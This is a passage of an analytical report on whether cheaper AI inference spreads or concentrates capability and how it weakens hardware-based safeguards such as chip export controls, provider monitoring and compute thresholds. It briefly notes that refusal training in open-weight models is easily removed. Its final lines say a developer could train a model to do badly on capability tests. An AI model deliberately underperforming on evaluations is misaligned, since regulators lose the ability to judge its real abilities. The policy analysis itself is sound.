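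SRAM chips and processors under HBM stacks mainly benefit servers and racks. Holding GLM 5.3 in SRAM would take about 930 Groq 3 chips, which only a provider with many customers could justify. Chips built to run a single model could suit a company that uses one small model all day, though chips made for Qwen3.6 27B in April 2026 would have been a version behind by August, when Qwen3.8 27B was available.

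## Whether cheaper inference spreads or concentrates capability

Cheaper inference would let some people run models they can't run today. It would also let the largest AI companies do more with the money they already spend. Whether capability then counts as spreading or concentrating depends on which of at least four meanings of "concentration" is used.

| Kind of concentration | Question | How to measure it |
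|---|---|---|
| Access | How many people can run a given capability? | Price and hardware needed for a fixed level of performance |
| Lag | How far do they trail the frontier? | Months behind the best model |
| Workload | Who does most of the world's AI work? | Shares of computing power, tokens or revenue |
| Supply | Who provides the models and chips? | Number of independent developers, hosting companies and chipmakers |

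Access to capable models can widen while computing power becomes more concentrated. A phone can now run a model that matches GPT-4o on several benchmarks, so access has widened a great deal since 2024. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the rest of the world.

### Why a fixed capability spreads

Capabilities that only a few companies can offer at first soon become cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites evidence that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The paper describes open-weight models as one of the main ways for countries in the Global South to gain AI capacity, since they can't afford to train comparable models.

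Open weights also let many companies sell the same capability. Du measures competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. For language-model inference, the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five. Du also finds that closed developers cut their prices after each major open release. But the strongest reasoning models still cost $10 to $30 per million tokens, and Du warns of a two-tier market in which most people can afford only economy models.

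*How Cheap Chips Could Put Frontier AI in Everyone's Hands* (2026), an essay written with research help from Claude, argues that people would depend even less on a few providers if they could buy a machine once and own the capability. The owner would need no subscription or internet connection, and nobody could monitor the owner's questions. The essay estimates that the parts would cost $60 to $115, including 64 GB of memory and a simple processor for models with three-valued weights.

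That estimate is too optimistic. Contract prices for DRAM have risen two- to threefold since the essay appeared in March, so the memory alone might now cost as much as the whole device in the estimate. According to the essay itself, the leading three-valued models also have at most about 8 billion weights. A 64 GB device could run a good small model, but not the best open models.

Free software has helped more people run models at home. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) studies llama.cpp, a widely used program that runs open models on ordinary computers. Volunteers and hardware companies outside the cloud GPU market can add support for new models and devices. The paper finds that these companies contribute mainly to make their own devices work well with AI. The program therefore widens access, while some control over supply passes to the companies that shape the software.

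### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* how falling costs can spread a capability without weakening the leaders. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training it. As chips and algorithms improve, an access effect lets people reach a given performance with less money, and a performance effect lets everyone reach a higher performance with the same money.

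Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train, and costs fall tenfold in each period. A lab with $100 million can afford the capability after one period, a company with $1 million after three, and an individual with $10,000 after five. By then, the lab's $100 million buys a model that would have cost $10 trillion at the start. The individual can now afford the original capability, but the lab can still spend 10,000 times as much.

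Pilz and colleagues wrote about training, and their basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. For inference, the access effect is stronger when the weights are open, because users pay only to run a model that someone else has paid to train. It is weaker when the weights are closed, because only the developer and its partners can run the model, so cheaper hardware benefits other users only if the developer lowers its price.

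The performance effect also applies to inference, partly because developers now run models heavily during training, so cheaper inference makes part of training cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for its initial training on text.

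Ord describes how a lab could go further, using the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to choose better moves than its network could pick without searching. DeepMind then trained the network to pick those moves directly, and repeated the process with the improved network. Within 72 hours, the program could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and it won their match 100 games to none. Ord considers it unclear whether this works for language models in general. If it does, a lab with cheap inference can afford more rounds of this training.

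Faster memory also allows larger frontier models. When a provider serves many users, each pass through the model reads nearly all the weights, so memory read time limits how large the model can be. Suppose a provider fills half of each GPU's memory with weights and half with caches, and wants each pass to take at most 38 milliseconds. A rack of 72 GB300 GPUs can hold about 21 trillion 4-bit weights and just meets that limit. Rubin has the same memory capacity but 2.8 times the bandwidth, so a provider could pass each token through a chain of four Rubin racks within the same 38 milliseconds and serve a model with 83 trillion weights.

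These are upper limits, since they ignore arithmetic and delays between racks, and developers may not be able to train models that large. But the largest open models are already too big for home computers. If developers use faster memory to serve even larger ones, the gap between frontier models and those people can run themselves will widen.

Large operators also keep their machines busier. Batching mainly makes up for slow memory, so new chips could remove some of the advantage large operators get from it. Taalas's HC1, for example, doesn't have to fetch its weights, so it can run efficiently for one user. But a person who wants 50,000 tokens a day would use it for only three seconds. If the card costs $4,000 a year, as Taalas's figures imply, those tokens would cost about $220 per million, compared with less than a cent per million on a card that is always busy. Idle time matters less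 for a chip inside a phone that the person would have bought anyway.

### When the leaders' advantage runs out

A lead in computing power is worth less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Extra spending on such tasks brings almost no benefit, so smaller companies catch up.

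*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical test for whether capability spreads or concentrates. It compares two developers who both start with effective computing power *C*. After *t* years, one has *a*ᵗ*C* and the faster-growing one has *b*ᵗ*C*. A measure of performance is "meek" if the difference between the two developers' scores eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers eventually get close to the limit. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, which rises only from 4.1 to 4.7 as *C* goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰ operations.

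The same improvement can look small or large depending on the measure. Suppose an agent works through a task in steps, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The leader's agent makes a tenth as many errors as the follower's, and later both agents' error rates fall tenfold.

| | Follower now | Leader now | Follower later | Leader later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
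| Chance of finishing a 10-step task | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Longest task it finishes half the time | 69 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |

For someone with ten-step tasks, such as a company that sorts customer complaints, the gap shrinks from about 9 percentage points to 1. But for someone who wants to hand over the longest possible task, such as a company that wants agents to run a research project, it grows from about 600 steps to about 6,200.

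Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to two users with equally well-trained models, one of whom can afford faster growth in inference. Benchmark scores have an upper limit, so the gap between the users eventually closes. The gap also seems to close on some measures without a theoretical limit. In board games, playing strength levels off as a program spends more time on each move. Extra inference also has sharply diminishing returns on the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

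A richer user can also run more copies of a model instead of letting one copy think longer. Cheap inference seems most likely to give the leaders a lasting advantage in this case, which Fogelson and colleagues leave to future work. The amount of useful work has no obvious limit, so a company with ten times as many agents could write or test far more software, even if everyone's agents were equally good.

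Direct competition can also preserve a lead. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world chess champion, but a chess engine still tends to beat a slightly weaker one. Pilz and colleagues expect similar effects in trading, law and entertainment, where a small advantage can win most of the reward. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't model prizes that always go to whoever ranks first.

The mathematics describes only the long run, and a gap that eventually closes may widen for years first. The argument also depends on smaller developers continuing to get better chips and algorithms, and leaders can slow them down by keeping their best methods secret.

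### When ability depends on how much inference one buys

Ord considers what would happen if developers stopped increasing initial training and improved models mainly by using more inference on each request, through longer reasoning or more attempts. Research he cites suggests that ten times more inference can help as much as three to ten times more initial training, though the gains often level off after a hundredfold or thousandfold increase in inference.

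Using more inference per request would have mixed effects on concentration. If each request took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could run only 1 percent as many copies of a new model, so a lab's first release would have less immediate effect. Users with more money would get better answers. Ord notes that by 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times more for the versions that used the most inference. But each additional customer would also cost more to serve, which would weaken economies of scale and might let smaller companies compete.

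Ord also argues that open weights would matter somewhat less, because people who download a model for free still have to pay for inference. If inference is the main cost, free weights save them little. He makes an exception for people who need only a few difficult answers, because they can afford to spend heavily on each one.

The premise holds only in part. Developers have kept making models larger, including the open ones. Researchers also dispute whether more expensive inference explains recent progress. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines whether agents are becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the cost of successful agents, relative to human labor, had not risen from one frontier model to the next. When it capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost of a task, the length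 of tasks agents could do still doubled about every three months. Replying to a related argument by Ord, Epoch AI argues in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

Cheaper chips would undermine Ord's claim about open weights in two ways. The more direct is that they make inference a smaller obstacle. A phone running the compressed Qwen3.8 27B at 13 tokens per second would need more than two hours to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. At ten times that speed, it would need about 13 minutes. Many tasks would become practical on a private machine, and the free weights would be more useful to the machine's owner.

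Cheap inference also brings more people close to the point where extra inference stops helping. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check the answers. A person who can afford ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of getting a correct answer, while a company that can afford 1,000 almost always gets one. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the person can afford 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 99.997 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent. Real gains are slower because some problems are much harder for the model than others, and many tasks have no reliable checker.

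The value of open weights also depends on how much closed developers charge above their costs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's profit margin on inference rose from 40 percent in 2025 to probably more than 80 percent for Claude Fable. At an 80 percent margin, tokens that sell for $10 cost $2 to produce, so a company that could run an equally good open model at the same cost would save $8. If chips then became ten times cheaper, the company would save $9.80, provided the closed price stayed the same. If the closed price also fell tenfold, it would save 80 cents, still 80 percent of the bill.

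Open weights would save little only if closed developers sold inference at close to cost, and their margins have been growing. Those able to capture the saving are mostly hosting companies and firms that keep their servers busy.

### Who uses the world's AI computing power

Computing power is the best available measure of who does most AI work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX) together used 20 to 30 percent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, of which data centers had probably installed only 12 to 16 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five labs, including the AI divisions of Google and Meta.

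| Lab | Computing power in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five labs used about 38 percent of the total if data centers had installed 16 million, and about half if they had installed 12 million. Other companies used the rest for open models, image generation, recommendation systems and other work. These shares include research and training as well as inference. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference in 2025.

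In May 2026 Epoch also illustrated how the shares might change. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's computing power, and theirs quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in 2.5 years and reach about 80 percent within five. Epoch doesn't present this as a forecast. Once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their computing power can't keep growing faster than chip production.

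Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects this to happen sooner. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Corner, summarizing the interview, reports that he assumes the leading labs' power capacity triples each year while the world's doubles. If the two companies started 2026 with the 15 to 20 percent that Epoch estimates, three years at those rates would give them 51 to 68 percent. His conclusion therefore follows from his growth rates, but those rates may not last.

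Recent data support part of the forecast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Some of this growth reflects higher prices for the same chips. Spending in the rest of the industry has also sped up. Five big technology companies spent 118 percent more on capital projects in that quarter than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch's illustration assumed a world total consistent with about 70 percent growth in spending. Faster construction leaves more chips for others, although OpenAI and Anthropic rent many of the new ones.

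The two companies can also outbid other buyers. Patel puts the basic cost of computing power at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Dwarkesh Podcast cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11 per GPU-hour, twice the market rate for short-term rental. More efficient chips would let the users who earn the most per megawatt earn even more and bid higher. Smaller buyers would benefit more from chips that don't compete for the same scarce parts, such as single-model chips made without HBM.

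Usage looks less concentrated when measured in tokens than in spending. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models. Chinese models, many of them open-weight, processed 46.4 percent of its tokens, compared with 35.7 percent for American models. Anthropic processed only 14.8 percent but received more than half of the money spent. The article also cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that all Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate open models' share of the whole market, because its users are unusually willing to switch models and the figures exclude customers who buy directly from the labs.

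Some powerful companies want supply to stay divided. In 龙's article *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, which is based on another interview, Patel says Nvidia supports smaller cloud companies and AI labs because a market dominated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would weaken its position. Google, for example, has its own chips.

### A tenfold fall in inference cost

Suppose new hardware makes every token ten times cheaper to produce, and that anyone can buy the hardware.

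A person who spends $20 a month on GLM 5.3 at its public price can make about 1,300 requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. If the price falls tenfold along with the cost, the same $20 would pay for 13,000 requests, or more than 400 a day. Nobody could read that many answers, so the extra tokens would be useful mainly for agents or longer reasoning. Running the model at home would still be expensive. A private server would cost $3,600 a year instead of $36,000, but half an hour of use a day would produce tokens worth only about $14 a year at the new public price. Privacy would cost much less than it does now, but the cloud would still be more than 250 times cheaper.

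**A mid-sized firm** has much more work to give to AI. 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, reports that SemiAnalysis, a heavy user with 90 employees, went from spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025 to about $11 million by mid-2026. If its suppliers cut prices in proportion to their costs, the same work would cost $1.1 million. A closed developer with an 80 percent margin could instead cut its price only by the dollar amount it saved, which would reduce the bill to about $9 million. The firm could get most of the saving by switching to open models, if they were good enough for its work.

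An organization whose inference gets cheaper would probably spend much of the saving on more AI. SemiAnalysis's AI bill falls for about a week after a more efficient model comes out, then rises because employees find new tasks for the model. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry, where usage has grown faster than costs have fallen.

A frontier lab could use the saving to improve its models. Anthropic's computing costs are running at about $40 billion a year. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference. If inference now takes half of the computing budget, a tenfold fall in its cost would free $18 billion and nearly double the money available for research and training. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of the past two years, so doubling it equals about six months of growth at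 that rate. The gain would be larger if cheaper inference also made reinforcement learning cheaper, and smaller if the lab used the freed chips to serve more customers.

Cheaper inference could shorten or lengthen the lag. If the saving comes from cheaper memory, a person could buy a 320 GB card for the price of today's 32 GB one. That card would hold a model with about 600 billion weights at 4 bits. The person's lag would probably fall from about eight months to between four and eight, since the best open models trail by four months. If the saving comes only from reading the weights faster, the person would run the same models faster. In both cases, the lab would also advance faster.

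Cheaper inference would probably make AI use more concentrated, even with everyone better off. Suppose individuals now use 20 percent of all tokens, and firms and labs use the rest. If lower costs led individuals to use three times as many tokens and firms and labs to use ten times as many, individuals' share would fall to about 7 percent.

| Kind of concentration | Effect of the tenfold fall | Direction |
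|---|---|---|
| Access | Many more people and firms can afford a given capability, especially with open weights | Spreads |
| Lag | Cheaper memory helps people at home, but labs can spend more on research | Unclear |
| Workload | Firms and labs have more tasks for extra agents than individuals do | Concentrates |
| Supply | More companies can afford to host open models, while closed models and chips still come from few companies | Little change |

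These scores would change if the saving reached only some kinds of hardware. Faster racks would help labs and hosting companies, and individuals would benefit only through lower prices. Cheap high-bandwidth flash in desktop computers would help people at home more and probably shorten their lag. Access to the most capable models would still depend on whether developers published the weights.

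## Laws and safeguards that rely on scarce hardware

Most people who gain access to cheaper inference will use it for ordinary work, but some will use it to cause harm. Several laws and safeguards against such harm assume that capable models need large or rare machines. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes this as part of a "Big Compute" paradigm, which assumes that only a few rich companies can build capable models, that regulators can estimate a model's abilities from the computation used to train it, and that the machines are too big to hide. Many of these assumptions concern training, so cheaper inference weakens some measures much more than others.

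| Measure | What cheap inference weakens | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | The need for many restricted chips to run a given model | Limits on training the largest models and running millions of copies |
| Monitoring by companies that serve models | The need to use such a company, if the weights are open | Control over closed models |
| Training-compute thresholds | The assumption that models below the threshold can do little harm | The tendency of new abilities to appear first in the largest models |
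| Tracking of large data centers | The assumption that only a large site can run many copies of a capable model | The visibility of frontier training and the largest services |

### How the US export rule scores a chip

American export controls on AI chips rest mainly on an entry called 3A090 in the Commerce Department's control list. The version in the Federal Register (2025) gives each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

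TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies, and if a chip handles several formats, its highest score counts. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

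The strictest category covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 points per square millimeter of die. A second category covers weaker data-center chips, such as those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Chips for laptops and other uses outside data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. License applicants still had to state TPP in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes US trade rules.

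A note to the entry lists "in-memory processors" and application-specific chips among the covered types, so the entry includes single-model chips and memory with built-in processors. Analog arrays are less clear, because the entry covers circuits with "one or more digital processing units" and the note doesn't mention analog chips. TetraMem's evaluation chip has a small digital processor beside its arrays and so fits the description, but IBM's 2023 speech chips had none. Multiplications inside analog cells probably count toward TPP, because its definition describes a calculation and doesn't specify the type of circuit.

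The question hardly matters for most of these chips because their scores are so low. The estimates below use performance figures from earlier sections and assume 8-bit inputs, except for the GB300.

| Chip | Basis of the estimate | TPP | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 GPU | 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second | 60,000 | Far above the top limit |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 tokens per second through 8 billion weights | about 2,200 | Close to the lower limits |
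| EnCharge EN100 laptop module | More than 200 trillion operations per second | more than 1,600 | Exempt below 4,800 as a laptop part |
| IBM and Micron flash chip | 524,000 weights every 360 nanoseconds | 23 | Far below every limit |
| Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM package | 614 GB per second of 4-bit weights | 20 | Far below every limit |

HC1's density is about 2.7, so exporting it to some countries would require a license if its TPP reached 2,400, but it's unclear whether it does. The rule uses a chip's theoretical peak, which must be higher than the speed Taalas measured. But if HC1 works as the company's patents suggest, its weights only select products that a few shared multipliers have already computed, and an exporter could argue that this selection isn't multiplication. A license requirement would achieve little anyway, since a buyer could run only Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are already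 public. The danger of a single-model chip depends on which model it holds, which TPP doesn't measure.

Memory with built-in processors is a bigger gap in the rule. A machine with 256 of Samsung's packages would hold 4 TB and read 157,000 GB per second internally, seven times as much as a Rubin GPU, but its total processing performance (TPP) would be only about 5,000. The rule adds up the performance of processors only within one integrated circuit, and the related entries for computers depend on whether the machine contains a chip over the limits. Such a machine would be difficult to build because large models are hard to divide among small memory banks.

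Stacked memory has a separate limit: DRAM needs a license for China if it delivers more than 2 GB per second per square millimeter of its package. The definition doesn't specify whether bandwidth inside the package counts. If it does, Samsung's memory, which reaches 614 GB per second internally, would exceed the limit in any package smaller than 307 square millimeters. If only the 77 GB per second that leaves the package counts, the memory would exceed the limit only in a package smaller than 38 square millimeters. The definition mentions only DRAM, so high-bandwidth flash would apparently be exempt even if it were as fast as HBM.

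### The H20 and memory bandwidth

TPP measures arithmetic, but memory usually limits decode. Somala argued in the 2025 essay *Ban the H20* that this left a large gap in the controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within the limits then in force. It had much less arithmetic capacity than the H100 but more memory (96 GB against 80) and more bandwidth (4,000 GB per second against 3,400). Somala reported that the H20 produced 20 percent more tokens per second at peak, with 25 percent less delay between tokens in small batches. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China.

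Somala also argued against delaying a ban, because a chip that is too old for training can serve models for years, so every H20 sold before a ban would add to China's capacity long afterward. This argument is strong, but his estimate of China's efficiency advantage is weaker. He calculated that with 15 times less hardware but 30 times better efficiency, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too. The evidence for the advantage was that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less than OpenAI's o1, but that figure appears to compare prices, and OpenAI's price includes its profit.

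American policy has since added a limit on memory bandwidth, but it also allows sales of stronger chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, instead of presuming they will refuse them. Nvidia's H200 falls within these limits. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its American sales, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the government also wants a 25 percent fee.

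Pillsbury describes DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between a chip and its DRAM. A chip that keeps its weights in SRAM or flash would therefore score near zero on the rule's DRAM bandwidth test, however fast it ran a model. The problem is limited for now because the rule also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared in January 2026. Nvidia unveiled Groq 3 two months later, so it does not meet that condition.

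Buyers can also evade the controls. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips, and that sum would buy about 1,000 GB200 racks. If each chip can serve more users, a smuggled shipment of the same size provides more inference.

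### Chinese chips on older processes

Export controls push China to make its own chips, which so far have mostly been conventional processors. According to Somala, Huawei planned to make 100,000 Ascend 910C chips and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. DeepSeek got about 60 percent of an H100's inference speed from a 910C, so the planned 910C output would equal about 60,000 H100s for inference, less than half a percent of the world's installed capacity at the end of 2025. Biren's BR100, made on a 7-nanometer process, rivals the A100.

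Compute-in-memory and stacked memory could suit Chinese factories because they depend less on the newest manufacturing processes. The analog test chips and HC1, for example, all use older processes. A processor that sits directly on its memory can decode quickly even if it is slow at arithmetic.

American controls affect these designs by restricting the tools used to make them. The control list includes machines that etch through-silicon vias, the vertical connections through the dies in a memory stack. It covers machines that etch quickly and very uniformly and can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Analog arrays and hardwired chips don't need stacked DRAM, so these tool controls would slow them less, but neither kind of chip has yet run a large model.

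### What small models can already do

Some harmful uses don't need restricted chips. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, first measured how quickly abilities move into smaller models. Puri averaged six benchmark results into one score for each of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. For each score and date, the study recorded the 25th-percentile size of the models that had beaten that score, as a typical small size. For a score of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The best score on the leaderboard was only 52 percent, and Puri notes that developers may tune models for these tests.

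Puri then estimated how much computing power a criminal or propagandist would need. The estimates were based on documented cases, including a network of automated accounts in the Brexit campaign and an email fraud that cost a company millions. Puri divided each case into the text, images and voice recordings a model would have to produce, and measured the arithmetic and memory bandwidth these tasks required on an Nvidia V100, a GPU from 2017. Puri then ran many simulations with different assumptions about factors such as image size and post length.

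Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s would be more than enough for any campaign, even by the highest estimates. The United States doesn't restrict exports of the V100 or of Apple's M2 Ultra, the other chip Puri used for comparison. The estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough, which Puri acknowledges is unproven. Some evidence supports the assumption. In experiments that Puri cites, a model with 7 billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and people recognized fake faces from a small image model only about 60 percent of the time.

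The Brexit network produced 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens per post, a laptop that writes 26 tokens per second could produce 100,000 posts in about two days. Scarce hardware therefore offers almost no protection against a campaign of that size now, and cheaper chips would change little. Cheaper chips would matter more where harm grows with the amount of computation. Puri accepts that limits on computing power help in such cases, and gives mass surveillance and automated drone swarms as examples.

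### Monitoring users

A company that serves a model can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. Cheap chips don't weaken these safeguards for closed models, because nobody else has the weights. Open weights let users run a model without going through the company. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can monitor every copy or withdraw the model. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

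The cost of hardware still provides a partial check on who runs the strongest open models. A person who can't afford a $150,000 server must use a hosting company or rent GPUs. A rental company knows who is paying and how many machines they use, though it usually can't see what they ask the model. A desktop computer with affordable high-bandwidth flash would remove that check, as gaming cards already have for smaller models.

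### Thresholds and data centers

The European Union's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Cheaper inference doesn't change the amount of training computation, but it lets more people run models below the threshold and use longer reasoning or more attempts. These models can be quite capable. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per active weight for each token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. At the same rate, a model with 27 billion weights would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

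Kembery points out that developers largely decide for themselves, with no agreed standard, whether models below the threshold are safe to release. Lowering the threshold would cover many more harmless models. Puri found the same difficulty with any strict limit on computing power. In the study, ordinary workloads such as protein structure prediction, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems each took more computation than any of the simulated campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop legitimate research and business.

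The threshold remains useful for finding new dangers. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders. They make an exception for specialized biology models, which may need little training.

Tracking large data centers also works better for training than for inference. Running 10,000 agents at once on a model like GLM 5.3, with each agent writing 20 tokens per second, would take about 120 of the $150,000 servers at 1,650 tokens per second each. Together they would draw about 850 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power of a one-gigawatt site. If new chips produced ten times as many tokens for the same price and power, 12 servers would be enough, drawing 85 kilowatts and costing under $2 million. A regulator would have little chance of noticing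 them. But anyone training a frontier model or running millions of agents would still need a large site.

### The critical period

Heim and Pilz call the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to other groups the "critical period." Developers can use this time to warn governments and build defenses with their stronger model before attackers have a weaker one. In their analysis, the period lasts until other groups can afford to train a similar model. It ends sooner if someone publishes the weights.

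In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, led by GLM 5.3, trail closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capability. Epoch also found that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for software flaws into working attacks before users received the updates.

In mid-2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has few such simulations and they include no active defenders. Its tests also can't show whether open models will soon match the unusually large gains that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

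These lags apply to anyone who can buy or rent a server. Small models that fit on a gaming card trail the best open models by roughly another four months on general benchmarks. Cheaper memory would shorten this extra delay, but the earlier lags depend on developers. The extra delay is a weak defense because renting eight H200s costs only about $39 an hour, so it mainly slows attackers who want to avoid leaving records with a rental company.

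Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has shown how much a defender can do in a few months. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla then got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. But Mozilla has expert staff and can update its users' software quickly, while a hospital with old equipment may need far longer than six months.

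So far there is no clear sign of widespread harm to individuals. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos detected no increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents. Three months is a short time, though, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies.

The critical period also offers little help where attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be in biology. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments could delay the spread of abilities that favor attackers by controlling access to computing power. That could slow groups that have to train their own models, but once a model's weights are public, a group needs only enough hardware for inference, which cheaper chips would make easier to get.

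### The benefits of private use

Private use also has large benefits. A doctor or lawyer can use a model without sending confidential records to another company. AISI adds that organizations can adapt open models to particular tasks, rely on a version the provider can't change or withdraw, and study the weights for safety research. Kembery notes that small models may be easier to audit. With cheaper hardware, poorer countries that rely on open weights instead of a few foreign companies would pay less to run them.

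Open models also help defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using their best models for exploiting security flaws. A volunteer who maintains free software may not qualify, but can use an open model to check the code. Z.ai held back GLM 5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. That is much shorter than the lag between closed and open models, but it allowed some testing with the actual model that attackers would later get.

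It is hard to keep these benefits while preventing misuse. If a company can't see a doctor's questions, it can't see a criminal's either.

### Proposals that depend less on hardware

Kembery proposes paying more attention to data and algorithms, controlling access to powerful models, protecting secret weights from theft, and overseeing computing spread across many small machines. The proposals would help most with models that are still closed, since better security can't recover weights a developer has published. Overseeing small machines could also mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. Kembery acknowledges the proposals' limits and warns that excessive regulation could concentrate power.

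Puri discusses several other approaches:

- **Testing abilities.** Regulators could judge models by what they can do instead of how much computation they used. This would require an expert regulator that keeps its tests up to date, and a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.
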